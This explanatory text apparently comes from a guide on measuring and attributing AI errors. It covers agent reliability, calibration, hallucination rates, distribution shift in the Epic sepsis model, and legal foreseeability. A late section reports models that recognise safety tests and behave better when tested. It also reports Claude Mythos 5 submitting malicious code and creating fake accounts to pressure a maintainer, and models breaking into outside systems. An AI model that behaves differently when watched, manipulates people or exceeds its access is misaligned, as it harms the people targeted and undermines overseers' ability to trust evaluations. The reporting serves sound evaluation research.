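An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task. If a task requires ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the agent completes the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Completing 95% of such tasks would require each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, measured per step, for an agent that fails about 40% of its tasks.

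The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the agent corrects half of its errors, 97.5% of steps end up correct and it completes about 78% of the tasks. If the errors all fall in the same few tasks, it could complete as many as 95%. The developer rarely knows which of these is closest to the truth, so measuring success on whole tasks is safer.

Repetition causes a similar problem. Two agents that each succeed 90% of the time can fail in different ways. One might always complete the same 90% of tasks and always fail at the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of completing any task. If a customer needs the same task done correctly five times in a row, the consistent agent manages it for 90% of tasks and the erratic one for only 59%. Testers can find the tasks at which the consistent agent fails, and its developer can warn customers about them. The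 erratic agent could fail at any task for any customer, so its developer can know the error rate but can't tell customers which tasks will go wrong.

Most published scores do not separate these two agents. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis generally averages over attempts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For an 80-task data analysis test, however, it runs each task five times and uses a stricter score, pass^5, which credits a task only if all five attempts succeed.

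Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency and several other aspects of reliability directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. They ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

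Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and larger models were frequently less consistent than smaller ones. Most handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to harmless changes in wording. A developer that tested only one phrasing of each request would have missed this sensitivity.

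These results cover only two kinds of task and one way of building an agent for each. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. But the study is good evidence that a rising accuracy score alone does not show that a system has become dependable. Tests can also be wrong. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A developer who relies on a test like the original may count some correct actions as errors and some errors as successes.

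### Confidence and calibration

The error rates discussed so far describe a system's overall performance. Some systems also give a confidence level for each output, which can give the operator some indication of how likely an error is in that particular case.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the outputs to which it assigns 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To check this, a tester groups outputs by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a system makes 100 diagnoses. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right, and assigns 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the weighted average is 9 points.

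Confidence figures can help a doctor decide which cases to check only if the system has discrimination, meaning that its confidence is usually higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A system that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, so the doctor cannot use its figures to choose between cases. A better system might assign 98% confidence to 900 of 1,000 cases and get 882 right, and assign 18% to the other 100 and get 18 right. It is also perfectly calibrated and right 90% of the time overall, but a doctor who checks its 100 least confident outputs would find 82 of its 100 errors, whereas checking 100 outputs at random would find only about ten.

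Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it had worsened. A developer could therefore accurately advertise better calibration while its customers still could not tell which outputs to check.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliable confidence figures let users decide whether to act on an output, check it or leave the decision to someone else. A signal of doubt can therefore shift some responsibility to the user. A doctor who knows only that an alarm misses one patient in ten has no particular reason to doubt tonight's result. If the screen shows "low confidence: review this patient", the doctor has such a reason and may be able to act on it. A doctor who ignores that message has a weaker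 excuse than one who had no warning.

How far responsibility moves depends on how well the signal predicted errors. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong. If the system marks 400 outputs as doubtful and 40 of those are wrong, the marked outputs have the same 10% error rate as the rest. Staff who learn to ignore such warnings are responding sensibly to a poor design. Responsibility also moves to the operator only if they saw the warning and had time to check the case. If the hospital turned off the confidence display to keep the screen simple, the hospital ignored the signal, not the doctor.

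A system that reports 99% confidence but is right only 80% of the time gives its operator a reason not to check its output. This strengthens the operator's excuse, so attention should turn to the developer that published the figure and to any deployer that knew it was unreliable.

### Guessing instead of declining to answer

A language model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. People often call an invented answer a hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures hallucination on 3,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Each model gets one attempt at each question and cannot look anything up. The test's "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

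Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

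These are not the chances that a given answer is wrong, because the rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. For some models, the firm's published scores make it possible to work out that chance too:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
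| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | about 13% |

The last column ignores partial answers. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newer model, has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than either, but users have more reason to trust the answers it gives. Which model is safer depends on what happens when a model declines to answer. A pharmacist can look up a dose elsewhere, but a customer service agent that often declines may send people away.

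A deployer could have found these figures before choosing a model, so it would be hard to argue that nobody knew the models sometimes guess. The figures are much less useful for estimating how often a particular product will be wrong, because the test questions are difficult and the models can't search for answers, while a hospital might give the model access to its drug database.

The rate also depends on the model's settings. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard later listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% at medium reasoning effort, compared with the 11% it had reported at high effort. Published rates go out of date quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. A year later, after the firm had removed questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 gave more than six correct answers for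 each wrong one. A party that relies on a published rate therefore needs to know which model, setting and date it applies to.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Ordinary tests reveal little about errors that occur once in millions of uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that complies with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such failure, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

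One solution is to test dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for this, a technique called importance sampling. For example, if 1% of real requests are risky and the system fails on 2% of those, they will cause about two failures in every 10,000 requests. A developer could measure the 2% with a few thousand risky requests instead of hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. But the developer has to know which requests are risky, and deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous.

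Developers can also use near misses to estimate the risk of rare failures, with a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. The developer scores each test prompt by how close the system came to failing, for example by the probability that it would produce a harmful response. The developer then plots the highest scores, usually the top ten, against how rare they are. If the points lie close to a straight line on a suitable scale, the developer extends the line to estimate how bad the worst case will be in a much larger number of uses.

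Suppose a developer scores 999 prompts and none causes a failure. The highest score is 12 and the tenth highest is 10. The method treats the top score as a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth as one in 100, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds two points. If this pattern continues, about one prompt in a million should score 18 or higher. If failures begin at a score of 17, the developer should expect about three in a million uses. The rule of three could only have ruled out failure rates above about 3,000 in a million. The forecast is far more precise because it uses the high scores that fell short of failure, but it depends on the pattern continuing well beyond anything the developer has observed.

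The line's forecast can be wrong if scores start to rise faster among rarer prompts, or if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. To test the method on real prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum took chatbot users' messages that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050 others, and the forecast probability was about 60 times too low.

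Eleven out of eleven is unlikely to be chance, although the models were not independent trials, since they came from only two families and faced the same kind of prompt. Developers who rely on the method should at least check whether it tends to underestimate the risk of their own systems.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small group that represents the test and a large one that represents real use. They use the small group to forecast the worst scores in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. In another, a simulated agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The researchers made the most dangerous tasks so rare that the small group usually contained none. Training cut the squared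 forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in the grid, so the typical error became roughly eight times smaller in the first and four times smaller in the second.

Training that makes failures easier to forecast can also make them more likely. In one run without the usual safeguard, the forecast for the password game improved considerably, but the model's highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers normally block changes that would raise a task's risk score, and with that safeguard the worst risks fell as well. They also tested a form of training that changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

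The trained models had at most eight billion parameters, and the two main experiments used artificial tasks, so it is too early to expect ordinary developers to use the technique. Forecasting from near misses is easier to adopt because it needs only the scores from a test the developer has already run. A developer that forecasts this way learns more than it could from the rule of three, provided that it records the assumptions along with the forecast.

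### What each party knew

A party knows an error rate in a useful sense only if the test was large and representative enough that the remaining uncertainty would not change its decision. People often say that a company "knew the error rate" when it had only a percentage from a test, but the same percentage can leave very different amounts of uncertainty. "90% accurate" could mean nine correct results out of ten, which is consistent with an error rate as high as about 45%, or 9,000 out of 10,000, which puts the error rate between about 9.4% and 10.6%.

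The company in the hospital case knew the alarm's miss rate only as an interval, 7% to 15%, for patients like those it had tested. Suppose nurses without the alarm would miss 12% of cases. The company's best estimate is that the alarm does better, but with no other evidence there is about a one in five chance that it does worse. If the company told the hospital that the alarm would reduce missed cases, it claimed more than it knew.

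Whether the hospital knew the interval depends on what the company told it. If the company reported 20 misses in 200, hospital staff could have calculated the interval themselves. If it reported only "90% accurate", they could not have, but they could have asked how many patients the company had tested.

The hospital could also have measured the alarm's miss rate on its own general wards before extending its use. Suppose 50 patients there had developed sepsis and the alarm had missed eight. The miss rate would be 16%, with an interval of about 7% to 29%, and it would come from the hospital's own patients and staff. But missed cases leave no obvious trace, so the hospital would have this figure only if someone had compared the alarm's records with the patients' final diagnoses.

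For maternity patients, neither organisation knew an error rate or an interval for it, only that the alarm sometimes missed people. Nobody had measured the risk to these patients, so it would be wrong to say that the hospital accepted a 10% risk on their behalf. The hospital did know that errors occurred, and it could have discovered that it had no figure for this group. Whether it was careless to go ahead without one is a separate question. The doctor probably knew less than either organisation, because the screen showed neither an error rate nor the system's confidence in the result.

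## Checking whether the system was used outside its tested conditions

The company tested its alarm on general-ward patients, and the hospital used it in maternity. An investigator has to find out what differed between the two settings and how much that could have changed the error rate. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025), a study of medical records, counts any difference in the joint pattern of inputs and outcomes as a shift. Almost every system in use has encountered a shift by that definition, so the kind and size of the shift matter more than whether one occurred.

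### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians usually distinguish three kinds:

- Changed inputs (covariate shift). An app learned to identify birds from daylight photographs, and people start using it at dusk. The birds are the same, but the pictures look different.
- Changed frequency of the outcome (prior probability shift). A spam filter moves from a company's public address, where half the messages are spam, to a private address that gets hardly any.
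- Changed link between input and outcome (concept shift). A website estimates house prices from size and location. A railway station opens nearby, and the same houses now sell for more.

The move to maternity could involve all three. Pulses run higher in pregnancy, sepsis may be rarer than on the general wards, and a pulse of 105 that would be a warning sign on a general ward may be ordinary in maternity. A hospital can correct for a change in how common sepsis is if it knows the new rate. A change in the link between pulse and sepsis is harder to correct, because the alarm's learned rule is wrong for the new patients and the hospital can discover this only from their outcomes.

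A change in frequency alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). For every 1,000 patients:

| | 10% of patients are ill | 2% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |
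| Ill patients missed | 20 | 4 |

The model has not changed, and the developer's sensitivity and specificity claims are still true. But nurses who learned on the first ward that half the alarms are real will find that only one in seven is real on the other ward, and may reasonably start to ignore them. The hospital could have predicted this from the developer's two figures and its own sepsis rate, without any new test.

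### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how far a developer's figures can differ from a hospital's. Epic Systems, which supplied health-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released this sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

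Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it detected, 660 received antibiotics in good time. An alert might have made a difference for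 the other 183, or one patient for every 38 stays with alerts.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, traced the gap to how Epic defined sepsis, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practice varies. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so a model can do well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. When the Michigan team removed the scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, the AUC fell to 0.63.

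Later evidence supports this explanation. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, cites an evaluation in which the model's figure fell from 87% to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. The figure fell to 53%, which is close to guessing, when the model used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

Part of the gap arose because Epic's test set an easier task, which would have produced a better figure even with identical patients. That part was not distribution shift. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes construct validity, which is whether a system measures what its users think it measures, from external validity. External validity is whether the evidence carries over to the people, circumstances, period and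 workflow in which the system is used. An investigator who looks only for differences between patients could miss a construct problem that was present from the start.

Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the threshold for its own staff. It also pointed out that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. The tuning argument is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by the company's own definition of sepsis.

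Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the original model also did badly in two county emergency departments. It detected 14.7% of sepsis cases and gave a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system trains further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. It beat the old version at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, but the sites differed considerably:

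| Health system | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even though both health systems use Epic's product and had trained it locally. The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing and worse in specialist centres, whose patients are more complicated. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital do its own validation of the model. The last column also matters because Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's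 first hour without a blood count. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 patient visits at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. Three standard definitions of sepsis gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when every separate prediction counts.

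The Massachusetts data also show that a large test can reveal little about a model's performance in maternity care. Among 1,397 admissions through obstetrics, only one patient met the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model. The AUC for that group was 0.80, with a narrow interval of 0.78 to 0.81, but it depended on where that one patient ranked. Under another definition, which also produced only one case, the AUC was 0.04.

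### How far performance can fall

Models often lose accuracy outside the setting where they were developed, as Epic's did. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC.

Those figures mix many causes. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) separated some of them by changing conditions in stages. They trained models to locate a person in a disused German mine from the way the rock distorts the Earth's magnetic field, which smartphones can measure. They compared precision for 112 configurations of the model. For each place, precision is the share of the model's identifications of that place that are correct, and they averaged this share over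 all places.

Median precision was 99% when the test data came from the same recordings as the training data, 80% on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 53% when both the phone and the person carrying it were new. The 99% was misleading because the recordings consist of overlapping stretches of a walk, so many test items had near-copies in the training data. Testing on the same recordings also did not help in choosing a model, because among configurations that had learned the task at all, a high rank on that test did not predict a high rank with a new phone or person.

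Thirty-four months later, one of the researchers walked the mine again with a phone that had not existed during training. Parts of the mine had since closed, leaving 42 of the original 95 combinations of place and walking direction. On those, the models that used the most reliable form of input reached a median precision of 42%, compared with 2.4% for guessing.

Scored on all 95 combinations, the same models had fallen from 66% to 19%, a drop of 47 percentage points. Counting the closed sections as failures accounts for about half of the drop. Another 21 points disappear if a neighbouring stretch of tunnel counts as a correct answer. The team had also had to reconstruct the markers from old plans, so some of the apparent errors may have been errors in the labels. Platte and colleagues conclude that real change in the magnetic signal explains between 2 and 23 points. They could not narrow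 this range even though they had every model and every recording. An expert in a court case who attributed all 47 points to ageing would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

A summary score could also hide serious errors. One group of models sent 41% of its answers to closed sections, yet looked as good as its rivals because the score for the remaining places ignored those answers. When the team trained one configuration 77 times, the average was far above chance even though 34 of the models failed completely. Since a company deploys only one trained model, Platte and colleagues would approve a system only if the weakest 5% of repeated trainings did well enough.

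### Noticing a shift during use

A deployer can look for changes in the inputs, the outputs or the outcomes. Inputs are the quickest to check because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. If pulses average 80 on the general wards and 90 in maternity, and typically vary by about 15 between patients, the difference would be unmistakable after a hundred admissions. But changed inputs don't always cause more errors, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes may change while the inputs look the same.

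Outputs are nearly as quick. In the worked example, the alarm sounds for 17% of patients when a tenth are ill and for 11.4% when a fiftieth are. If only the frequency has changed, staff can work backwards from the alarm rate to the new frequency:

frequency of illness = (alarm rate − 10%) ÷ 70%

Here the 10% is the false alarm rate, and the 70% is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. An alarm rate of 11.4% gives a frequency of 2%. The calculation fails if the detection rate or the false alarm rate has also changed.

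COVID-19 provided a real example. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the original Epic model's alerts around each hospital's first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before to three weeks after, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong, and the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The increase was therefore a reason to investigate the model's accuracy, but it did not prove that the model had become less accurate.

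Nurses notice extra alarms immediately, but missed cases can be found only by comparing the alarm's record with later diagnoses, which takes a long time in a small group. Suppose the alarm misses 30% of sepsis patients in maternity instead of 10%, and the ward sees five cases a year. After two years, the hospital would expect three misses in ten cases. An alarm with a true miss rate of 10% would miss three or more of ten cases about 7% of the time, so even two years of complete records would not be enough to establish that the alarm performs worse in maternity.

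Some outcomes never appear in the records. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a hiring system, whose owner learns how well the people hired performed but not how the rejected applicants would have done. The sepsis studies have a related weakness. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics as sepsis cases, so a patient whose sepsis was never treated does not count as a miss. They also warn that an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Running the model silently, as in Massachusetts, avoids this second problem, but a hospital that already depends on the alarm can't easily hide it from staff.

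### Why confidence figures can fail

A system's reported confidence usually depends on the same training data as its answers, so it may not drop when the system meets unfamiliar cases. In the worked example, displaying "47% chance of sepsis" beside each alarm would be accurate on the first ward, but the screen would still show 47% on the second ward, where the true figure was 14%. A hospital that knows how common sepsis is on each ward can correct the figure by rescaling the odds, but the alarm can't do this unless someone supplies the new frequency.

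Changed inputs can make a model more confident where it has no evidence. A model that learned from pulses of up to 140 that risk rises steadily may extend that trend to a pulse of 180. If the link between readings and outcomes changes, the confidence figure can stay the same, because the model still runs the same calculation on the same readings. Some scores are not probabilities even in familiar conditions. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the Epic model did not mean a 60% risk.

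Developers sometimes train the same model many times and use the spread of results to measure uncertainty, but this spread reflects chance variation in training and can miss the effect of new conditions. In the mine study, Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 299 times. The median precision on a held-out phone was 95.3%, and only about one model in twenty scored below 94.9%. On the recordings made 34 months later, the median for the same 299 models was 40.7%.

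### What past behaviour can establish

Parties often defend themselves by pointing to a good record. They may argue, for example, that the system had worked well for two years, so nobody had reason to expect the error. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine mathematically how much observers can infer from such a record. They consider an AI agent that chooses the decision it expects to have the best result, based on an internal model of causes and effects. They assume that this model is accurate for the setting in which people have observed the agent, and that the observers have unlimited data from that setting. They then ask whether the observers can rule out any decision in a new setting.

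One of their theorems covers an agent that learns that something about certain variables has changed, but not what. In that case observers can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have recorded, because different internal models can produce identical behaviour in the old setting and opposite behaviour in the new one.

To illustrate the underlying problem, Bellot and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the original population, A works for two in five patients and B for three in five. The agent then encounters patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. According to one internal model, A would now work for one in five and B for four in five, so the agent would choose B. According to another, A would work for four in five and B for two in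 five, so it would choose A. Both models match every observation from the original patients, including each combination of treatment, blood pressure and result.

Prediction becomes possible when observers know more about the change. If they know exactly which condition the new setting imposes, what matters is how common that condition was before. In the simplest version, with two treatments, a good or bad result and no other information about the patient, observers can rule out A if

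P(condition present and B succeeds) + P(condition present and A fails) > 1

Suppose 90% of past cases had the condition, and that among those B succeeds 80% of the time and A fails 60% of the time. The sum is 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26, which exceeds 1, so the agent will not choose A. Neither term can exceed the frequency of the condition, so if fewer than half of past cases had it, the sum stays below 1 and the test cannot rule anything out. In the blood pressure example, only 40% of past cases had the condition.

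Observing the agent in several settings narrows the possibilities further, as does knowing which variables affect which. Data on the new patients can also help, but not always enough. When Bellot and colleagues supposed that 90% of the new patients had high blood pressure instead of 40%, their method still could not rule out either treatment.

The theorem shows only what is logically possible, so it does not imply that an agent will behave badly after a change, or is likely to. It also applies to agents that pursue a goal, which a simple sepsis alarm does not. Even so, it weakens a defence based on the system's good record. A party that knew conditions had changed but had not found out how could not rely on past behaviour alone to show that the system was still safe. It could have made the record more useful by finding out what had changed.

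### Language models and the tests they recognise

A tester can at least describe the population that a sepsis alarm serves, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed population of inputs. Users can type anything, and what they type changes as they discover new uses. Deployers also add instructions and connect new tools. A developer can sample last month's conversations, but next month's may differ, so whether a use falls outside the tested conditions becomes a matter of degree. An investigator can still compare the harmful conversation with the tests in specific respects, such as subject, language, length and tools involved.

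The test itself may also affect a model's behaviour. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a news summary of 3 December, reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and misbehaves in 0.5% of tasks it treats as tests and 5% of tasks it treats as real. The measured rate will be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%, while the rate in use is 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 1.4% but would not reveal the 5%.

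A model's belief that it is being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, October 2026), no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

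The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This weakens the case for dismissing the result as something that would never happen in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

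Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's reruns, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Until someone separates these two effects, a developer cannot assume that its customers will see the same lower attack rate.

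Tests can also differ from use in more ordinary ways. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems in four other incidents. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. Any estimate of a released model's risk based on those incidents has to allow for both differences.

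### Who could have noticed, and who had to look

In the invented case, the hospital had the best chance of noticing the change. It made the change itself, on a known date, and could have compared the company's test records with its own maternity admissions before anyone relied on the alarm there. The company could have noticed only if the hospital told it about the extension or the alarm sent data back. Such data would have shown a sudden group of younger patients, all pregnant or recently pregnant, which would have been hard to miss. The doctor could see individual alerts but had no way to measure how many patients the alarm missed.

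The developer may be better placed to detect a change that affects many customers. One hospital with a high rate of false alarms can't tell whether its patients are unusual or the product is poor, but a company that collects results from hundreds of hospitals can compare them. A deployer is also unlikely to find a problem in how the developer defined the outcome unless the developer discloses the definition. The University of Michigan had the researchers and data to recalculate Epic's figure, but a small hospital might have neither.

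Someone may be able to notice a change without having a duty to look for it. Wong, Cao and colleagues hold that health systems are responsible for quickly assessing AI alerts and disabling them if necessary, and Epic, in its reply, similarly left the tuning to each hospital. That is reasonable for changes a hospital makes or can see, such as a new ward or a new mix of patients, but less reasonable for weaknesses that only the developer could have known about. The same division arises when drivers use Tesla's Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, since both the driver and the manufacturer may be able to tell where the car is.

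Much of the existing guidance is voluntary. Mukundan and colleagues note that NIST's playbook recommends responding when people use a system outside its validated conditions. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that every warning signal have a planned response and a named person in charge of it. Otherwise nurses may notice the extra alerts, the software team the changed inputs and the company the unusual results, while each assumes that someone else is investigating. Contracts can assign these duties in advance. If nobody assigned them, the duty to investigate falls most naturally on whoever changed the conditions and could stop using the system, which in the maternity case was the hospital. The company shares that duty if it knew the system had been extended to maternity, because it also knew that its tests had included no maternity patients.

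## Deciding what could have been foreseen, and by whom

In the hospital case, the company and the hospital both say that they could not have foreseen the missed diagnosis. Whether that is true depends on how precisely they describe it. Suppose the hospital has 200 patients with sepsis a year, five of them among its 2,000 maternity patients. Suppose also that the alarm misses one sepsis patient in ten on every ward, and that one missed patient in ten suffers permanent kidney damage. The chances, looking ahead, would have been:

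| Description of the event | Chance |
|---|---|
| The alarm misses someone with sepsis this year | Almost 100% |
| It misses a maternity patient with sepsis this year | 41% |
| It misses a maternity patient this year, whose kidneys then suffer permanent damage | 5% |
| All of this happens to one particular maternity patient | 1 in 40,000 |

All four descriptions fit what happened. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. Neither extreme would work as a legal test. If it were enough to foresee that the alarm would miss someone, every harmful error would be foreseeable and the requirement would exclude nothing. If the defendant had to foresee which patient the alarm would miss, even a drunk driver could escape liability by saying that nobody could have known who would be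 crossing the road.

### How courts choose the description

English courts ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. The rule comes from a 1961 case, *The Wagon Mound*. A ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and welding at a nearby wharf set the oil alight. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's operator was not liable for the fire. The operator could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but on the evidence it could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

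A defendant can be liable for harm even if the way it came about was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he suffered severe burns. The House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

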